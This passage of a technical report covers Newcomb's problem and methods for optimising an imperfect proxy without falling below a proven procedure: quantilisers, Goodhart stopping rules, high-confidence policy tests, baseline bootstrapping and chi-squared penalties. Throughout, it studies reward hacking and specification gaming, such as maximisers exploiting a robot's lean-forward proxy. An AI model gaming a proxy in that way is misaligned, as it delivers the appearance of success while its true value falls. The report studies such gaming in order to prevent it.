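Most of the reasons given so far for following rules would disappear if people had better information and could calculate effortlessly and without error. In Newcomb's problem, those improvements would make no difference. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, people with a settled habit of taking one box average $900,000, while people who take both average $101,000, however well they calculate.

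Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the act, so it values the two acts at these averages and favours taking one box. Causal decision theory favours taking both, for the reason given earlier. Both calculations are exact, so neither approximates the other. On the usual account, the theories differ on which expectation a rational agent should maximise.

People who take one box famously taunt those who take both with the question "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The causal theorist replies that the taunt is based on comparing people who faced different boxes. When the closed box was full, those who took both left with $1,001,000 and those who took one left with $1,000,000. When it was empty, those who took both left with $1,000 and those who took one left with nothing. Two-boxers are poorer on average only because the predictor seldom gave them a full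 box, and they could not change that by the time they chose.

Some causal theorists add that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene thinks this makes their position look better than it is, because the predictor rewards a predicted act, whatever theory, if any, the agent follows. He thinks people who judge rationality by the effects of acts should simply accept that rational agents end up worse off here.

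The taunt also works against evidential theorists. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box only if she expected the chooser to leave the $1,000 in the other. Someone who sees the million gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one, so causal and evidential decision theory both favour taking both. The predictor foresees this, so followers of either theory usually find the large box empty.

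### Success-first theories

Greene calls theories success-first if they aim to leave the agents who use them better off in problems of both kinds. He compares decision theory to testing a drug, where an investigator varies one thing and observes the effect. In Newcomb's problem, if the investigator varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes does better. If the investigator instead varies the agent's theory and lets the predictor respond, theories that favour taking one box do better.

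Greene therefore rejects the usual account of the dispute. In his view, even someone who thinks only about causes can favour taking one box, if she evaluates the effects of adopting a theory instead of those of a single act. The disagreement is then about what to evaluate, and still not about errors in the calculation.

A third problem shows that success-first theories sometimes differ from evidential ones. Susan enjoys smoking and believes that it doesn't cause cancer, but that a medical condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Abstaining would be evidence that she doesn't have the condition, but neither her act nor her theory affects whether she has it. In both versions of Greene's experiment, abstaining would therefore only deprive her of the pleasure of smoking.

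| Theory | Closed box | Transparent boxes | Susan's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Take both | Take both | Smoke |
| Evidential | Take one | Take both | Abstain |
| Success-first, as Greene wants it | Take one | Take one | Smoke |

Evidential theorists dispute their entry in the last column. Some argue that Susan would already notice her urge to smoke, and that once she takes the urge into account, smoking is no further evidence that she has the condition.

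Greene thinks nobody has yet worked out a fully satisfactory success-first theory. David Gauthier proposed that agents should carry out a plan if it was the best plan at some earlier time, but he didn't specify which time, and the best plan changes once the predictor has made her prediction. Edward McClennen's agents keep resolutions they have actually made, but this helps only if they hear about the predictor in advance, and in the usual story they don't.

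Christopher Meacham's agents do what they would have committed themselves to before they had any evidence. They don't need advance warning, but on a causal reading they must assign a probability to the prediction not having been made yet. With a nearly perfect predictor, committing to one box gains $1,000,000 if the prediction is still to come and loses $1,000 if it has already been made, so the commitment is worth making only if that probability exceeds about one in a thousand. Greene doubts that an agent without any evidence could have such a probability.

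Greene's own test has limits too. If the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, the agent's choice of theory cannot have influenced it, so the experiment measures the effect of whatever produced the agent. He also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable problem.

The two sides agree about someone who can commit herself before the prediction. Her commitment affects what goes into the box, so the causal calculation also favours taking one box. The one-boxers' record shows what she can expect if she adopts their habit. But if someone hears about the boxes only after the prediction, the causal theorist will say that the record mostly shows what the predictor gave to other people.

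## Improving on a proven procedure without falling below it

Most agents who have both a proven procedure and a proxy can combine them, although Newcomb's problem forces a choice between following a habit and calculating. They can use the proxy to choose among the procedure's own actions, follow the proxy only to a limited extent, penalise departures from the procedure, or test each change before adopting it. Some of these methods protect against a proxy that leaves something out, while others protect only against noisy estimates of a value the agent can measure.

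### Quantilisers

People rarely carry out a procedure exactly the same way every time, so it usually covers a range of actions. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed using a proxy to choose within that range. Her q-quantiliser ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). With q = 1, it follows the procedure. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action in the procedure's range.

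Let D(a) be the probability that the procedure takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser does. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q under the procedure, so rescaling them to sum to one divides each by q. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is a cost that the proxy misses, and c(a) is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

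If q = 0.1 and the procedure's average cost is 0.01, the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 0.1. The agent doesn't need to know which actions are costly, only the procedure's average cost.

Suppose the procedure takes an action that does damage of 10 once in a thousand times, so it loses 0.01 on average, and the proxy ranks that action highest. The 0.1-quantiliser takes it once in a hundred times and loses 0.1 on average, while a maximiser takes it every time and loses 10. If the ranking had nothing to do with damage, the quantiliser would lose only 0.01 on average, the same as the procedure.

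A q-quantiliser has the highest expected proxy score of any method that keeps expected harm within 1/q times the procedure's, whichever actions turn out to be harmful and however harmful they are. To guarantee this, a method can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as the procedure does, because all the harm might come from that action. The quantiliser scores highest within this limit because it gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows. Choosing the best of ten actions drawn from the procedure also keeps expected harm within ten times the procedure's, but the chosen action ranks at the 91st percentile by proxy score on average, compared with the 95th for a 0.1-quantiliser.

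To see how strict an agent should be, suppose the proxy scores of the procedure's actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each action's true value is its score minus a hidden loss that averages 0.01.

| q | Average proxy score | Highest possible expected cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the procedure) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
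| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.00 | −0.005 |

The guarantee is highest when q is about 0.14. When q is below 0.02, the guarantee no longer rules out doing worse than the procedure, although that may still be unlikely.

### Comparison with satisficing

A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set threshold, but the threshold doesn't determine which acceptable option it takes. If the damaging action in the example passes the threshold, a satisficer might take it every time. It might also delegate the decision to a maximiser, since maximising is an effective way to pass a threshold. MIRI argues that a quantiliser can avoid this, because it will rarely delegate to a maximiser if the procedure rarely does.

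If an agent draws actions at random from the procedure and takes the first one that passes a modest threshold, and a tenth of draws pass, the agent is a 0.1-quantiliser. The damage is limited because the agent samples from the procedure, not because the threshold is modest.

### When a quantiliser can do worse than the procedure

The bound on cost assumes that the proxy never underestimates an action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends it to actions with a hidden benefit of up to b. If the procedure's hidden costs exceed its hidden benefits by at most k on average, the quantiliser's expected true value is at least

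average proxy score − k/q − b(1 − q)/q

The last term matters when large hidden costs and benefits offset each other. Suppose 10% of a procedure's actions have a hidden loss of 5, and the other 90% have a hidden benefit of 0.56. These cancel out, so k is about zero. But if the proxy ranks the harmful actions highest, a 0.1-quantiliser takes only those actions, with a hidden loss of 5 each time.

Carey shows that if the proxy can underestimate an action's utility without limit but overestimate it by at most a fixed amount, either imitating the procedure or maximising the proxy offers the best guarantee. If the proxy can err without limit in both directions, only imitation offers any guarantee.

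He also warns against maximising a weighted sum of the proxy and a reward for imitation. Such an agent may choose an action the procedure never takes, and the procedure's record provides no evidence about that action's hidden cost.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, the proxy for progress rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, so an agent trained to maximise the proxy leaned over and fell. Maximisers exploited the proxy in all three tasks and got less true reward than quantilisers. But quantilisers clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game.

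A shortage of examples may explain part of this. The agents learned from recorded games, and the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is only about four games. The guarantee covers an exact quantiliser, not one that imitates a few examples imperfectly. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantiliser more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems slightly harsh, because developers use best-of-n selection, which limits harm in much the same way.

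### Stopping before true value declines

Quantilisers don't use any information about how wrong the proxy is. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses an estimate of the proxy's error to decide when an agent should stop improving its proxy score.

They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies form a convex shape with flat sides. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so every reward function has a direction in which reward rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and that of true reward measures how wrong the proxy is. At 0°, all policies rank in the same order under both rewards.

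An agent that increases the proxy as steeply as possible starts by moving in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the direction of true reward, true reward rises too. When the agent reaches a side of the shape, it has to move along that side. The new direction still increases the proxy, but it may be more than 90° from the direction of true reward, in which case true reward falls.

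For example, suppose a policy has two coordinates, x and y, both 0 at the start. The proxy is U = y and the true value is V = x + y, so the angle between them is 45°. The possible policies have y ≤ 1 − x/2 and x ≥ −3.

| Position (x, y) | Proxy U | True value V | Proxy gain per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | |
| Reaches the side (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reaches the corner (−3, 2.5) | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.45 |

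The agent gains on both the proxy and true value until it reaches the side. After that, it keeps gaining on the proxy but loses true value, and it ends up with less true value than it had at the start.

Suppose the agent knows only that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. If it moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, its angle to the direction of true reward is at most φ + θ. True reward can't fall as long as this sum is at most 90°, which is the same as cos φ ≥ sin θ. Since cos φ is the proxy gain per unit of distance divided by the steepest possible gain, the agent can check this without knowing true reward. It should stop when

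proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × steepest possible gain

In the example, sin 45° is 0.71 and the steepest gain is 1, so the agent should stop at the side, where the gain would fall to 0.45.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the proxy gain per unit of distance only decreases along the path, this rule picks the policy with the best worst-case true reward. Their agents started from random behaviour, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that starts from a proven procedure. No step can lower its true reward as long as θ is large enough.

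Researchers tested 30,400 combinations of environment, proxy and settings, including grid worlds and randomly generated problems. In 19.3% of them, true reward rose and then fell as the agent optimised the proxy. This frequency depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so we can't infer from it how often real proxies fail. It also includes cases where true reward fell from its peak but still ended higher than it started.

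The stopping rule prevented the decline in every case, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment's type and size. The example above shows why. If true value were y − x instead of x + y, the angle to the proxy would still be 45°, and the agent would still stop with a true value of 1, even though continuing to the corner would yield 5.5.

The agent also needs a reliable value for θ. If θ is too large, the agent stops too early, and if it is too small, the agent may lose as much as one that never stops. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from a costly but accurate measure of true reward, such as expert judgement. Computing the exact path is infeasible in large environments, so they approximated it even in their experiments.

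### Testing each change against the procedure

An agent that can measure true value, at least in past data, doesn't need to assume anything about how wrong the proxy is. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, take records of past decisions, a minimum acceptable performance and a permitted error rate, such as 5%. The minimum can be the current policy's average. The method has three steps:

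- Use a fifth of the records to find the most promising new policy.
- Use the rest to calculate a lower limit for its performance, with 95% confidence.
- Adopt the new policy if this limit is at least the minimum, and otherwise keep the old one.

The probability of adopting a policy that falls below the minimum is then at most 5%. As with sample splitting, the test data must stay separate. If the agent tested two policies on the same data and adopted whichever passed, this probability could reach 10%.

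Because the records come from the old policy, Thomas and colleagues use a form of inverse probability weighting. For each decision in a record, they divide the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the old policy's, and the product of these ratios is the record's weight. If the new policy takes each recorded action with probability 0.9 and the old one with probability 0.5, a record of ten decisions gets a weight of about 360. A few such records can dominate the average, which is why the method can require a lot of data.

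In a standard test where a simulated car has to climb a hill, the most conservative version needed 900 recorded attempts before it changed the policy. Restricting the search to policies close to the original reduced this to 400. A version that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data could find improvements with as few as 50 attempts, though its guarantee is only approximate. The methods adopted a policy worse than the minimum in less than 0.6% of cases in this test, and never in a small grid world or a marketing simulation built from a large company's data.

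All this assumes that the future resembles the past. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people who want to manipulate a measure have a reason to wait until testing is over, so a new policy can pass the test and fail later. The test also detects only losses in what it measures, so a policy that passes a test based on clicks may still lose customers.

Thomas and colleagues search for a policy that should perform well and is likely to pass the test. The inference-aware method that Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin proposed in 2025 explicitly calculates the trade-off between these two goals.

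### Keeping the procedure where data are thin

A test accepts or rejects a new policy as a whole, even though the agent may have plenty of data about some decisions and very little about others. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, let the agent change only the decisions it has enough data about. If the records contain fewer than N examples of an action in a given state, the new policy takes that action as often as the old one did. It assigns the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N examples.

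For example, suppose N is 10 and the agent has three possible actions in some state.

| Action | Old probability | Times observed | Estimated value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 60 | 6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 9 | 0.2 |

An agent that trusted the estimates would always choose C on the basis of four observations, a typical case of the optimizer's curse. Laroche and colleagues' agent shifts from A to B and takes C as often as the proven procedure does. A second version may also take a rarely observed action less often than the procedure does, but never more often. This version has no formal safety guarantee, though it was even safer than the first in experiments.

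Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the first version performs worse than the old policy by no more than a margin for uncertainty minus the estimated improvement. Earlier theorems required enough data about every action in every state, but this one requires it only for the actions whose probability the agent can change freely.

The margin is extremely conservative. With 25 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and 95% confidence, reducing it to a tenth of the largest possible return would require an N of about 33 million. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which develops a more gradual version of the method, uses an N of 10. The theorem guarantees nothing useful when N is that small, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

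Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets for each environment and compared methods by their average result and the average of their worst 1% of results. They report that their method was safer than existing ones and performed better on average. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) summarises later comparisons in which the original and gradual versions of the method were the most reliable. A simpler method, which lowers the estimated reward of rarely tried actions, matched them on average performance in one benchmark but did worse in another. The same paper extends the guarantee to cases where the agent has records of what people did but must estimate the policy they were following.

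### Penalties for departing from the procedure

A designer can subtract from the proxy a penalty that grows as the agent departs from the procedure, instead of forbidding certain changes. The usual penalty for language models, KL divergence, can fail when the proxy's errors have thick tails. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed a different one in 2025. They define reward hacking as optimising a proxy that is correlated with true reward under a reference policy, and getting less true reward than that policy would, which this report calls a loss against the procedure.

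Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, which for a single decision is

χ² = Σ D(a) × (Q(a)/D(a) − 1)²

A short derivation shows why this helps. Measure U and V in standard deviations from their averages under the procedure, and let r be their correlation, which must be positive. We can then write U as rV + √(1 − r²) × W, where W is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with true value and also has a standard deviation of 1. Switching from D to Q changes the average of W by at most √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Therefore

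gain in V ≥ (gain in U − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

For a quantiliser, χ² is 1/q − 1. The next table lists gains in standard deviations, assuming a correlation of 0.9 and normally distributed proxy scores.

| Actions kept | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed gain in true value | Actual gain if U and V are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
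| Top 5% | 2.06 | 0.18 | 1.86 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | −1.86 | 2.40 |

An agent that knows only the correlation between the proxy and utility should keep about the top 20%. If it also knows that the two are jointly normal, it can safely keep a much smaller fraction.

The chi-squared penalty is also large in the earlier example where KL divergence was small, in which the probability of a faulty answer rose from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. The chi-squared divergence there is about a million.

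No penalty on departures from the procedure makes a proxy useful if the proxy is negatively correlated with true value among the procedure's ordinary actions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies in a small artificial example where the original policy has a true reward of 0.31. Proxy A overrates rare, poor outputs. As the penalty weakens, true reward rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. Proxy B's worst error is on an output that is already common, and true reward falls from the start. A strong penalty limits the damage with Proxy B, but the agent would do better to ignore the proxy.

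### When the procedure is poor or out of date

One objection is that staying close to a procedure is of little use if the procedure is bad. If the procedure's average hidden cost is 3 instead of 0.01, the limit on a 0.1-quantiliser's average hidden cost is 30. A quantiliser also can't discover a good action that the procedure never takes.

The objection that the proven procedure may be poor is serious for quantilisers and penalties, but less so for testing. A poor procedure sets a low minimum for new policies, so the guarantee of reaching it adds little, but good policies pass easily and the agent can still adopt the most promising one.

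An outdated record is more dangerous because it can make the test give the wrong result. Suppose a procedure used to yield 8 and now yields 4. A new policy that yields 6 would fail a test against the old figure, even though it would be an improvement. If the procedure now yields 10 instead, a policy that yields 9 could pass the test and lower the yield.

An organisation can guard against both mistakes by continuing to use the procedure in a random tenth of cases and comparing the results with those of the new policy. If the new policy is better by 1 per case, the organisation gives up an average of 0.1 per case. This works well when results arrive quickly, as in online advertising, and less well when they take years.

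### Many small departures

A limit on harm that holds for one decision can fail over a series of decisions. Suppose the procedure enters a 20-digit code of zeros and ones by picking each digit at random. A quantiliser with q = 0.5 can choose the higher-scoring digit each time, so it can enter any code. The procedure would enter that same code about once in a million attempts. If the code triggers something harmful, the quantiliser's expected harm is no longer limited to twice the procedure's.

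Applying the quantiliser once, to the whole code, restores the limit. The limit also holds if the harms from separate decisions simply add up, because each decision then does at most twice as much harm as before. It can fail when harm depends on a combination of decisions, and agents who plan one step at a time may not foresee that harm.

Repeatedly updating the procedure has a similar effect. If an agent keeps the 10% of its actions that score highest on the proxy, treats the result as its new procedure, and repeats this twice with the same proxy, it ends up with the top 0.1% of the original actions. Its expected harm can then be up to 1,000 times that of the original procedure. The agent can avoid this by measuring the true value of each new version in use before building on it.

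The risk of error also adds up over repeated tests. Thomas and colleagues first stated that the probability of ever adopting a policy below the minimum was at most twice the error rate, however many rounds they ran. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to the number of rounds times the error rate. With 20 rounds at 5%, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. An error rate of 0.25% per round would bring the limit back to 5%, but in a simple normal test each round would need about twice as much data to have the same chance of detecting an improvement.

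If each new policy is compared only with the one before it and may be 0.05 worse, 20 successive policies can lose 1 in total without any of them breaking the rule. Comparing every policy with the original minimum prevents this gradual decline.

### How much caution gives up

Strict tests reject many real improvements. Suppose the procedure yields 8, an option yields 9, and single results have a standard deviation of 5. After 25 trials, the option has only a 26% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence, even if we know the procedure's value exactly. Raising this chance to 80% takes about 155 trials.

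The adopt-or-reject calculation shows when this caution is worthwhile. The next table uses the same assumptions, with a standard deviation of 1 for the error in the estimate.

| Rule | Expected gain | Share of adopted options that are worse than the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt if the estimate is positive | 0.28 | 25% |
| Adopt if it passes a test at 95% confidence | 0.14 | 6% |

The test halves the expected gain, so an organisation that cares equally about gains and losses should instead adopt any option with a positive estimate. The test becomes the better rule if a loss matters more than about 3.5 times as much as a gain of the same size. This could easily be true of a medical treatment whose harm is permanent, but is unlikely for a web page that the company can change back the next day.

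Better measurement reduces the conflict. With about 11 times as much data, the standard deviation of the error would fall from 1 to 0.3, and the test would keep almost 90% of the gain from adopting every option with a positive estimate.
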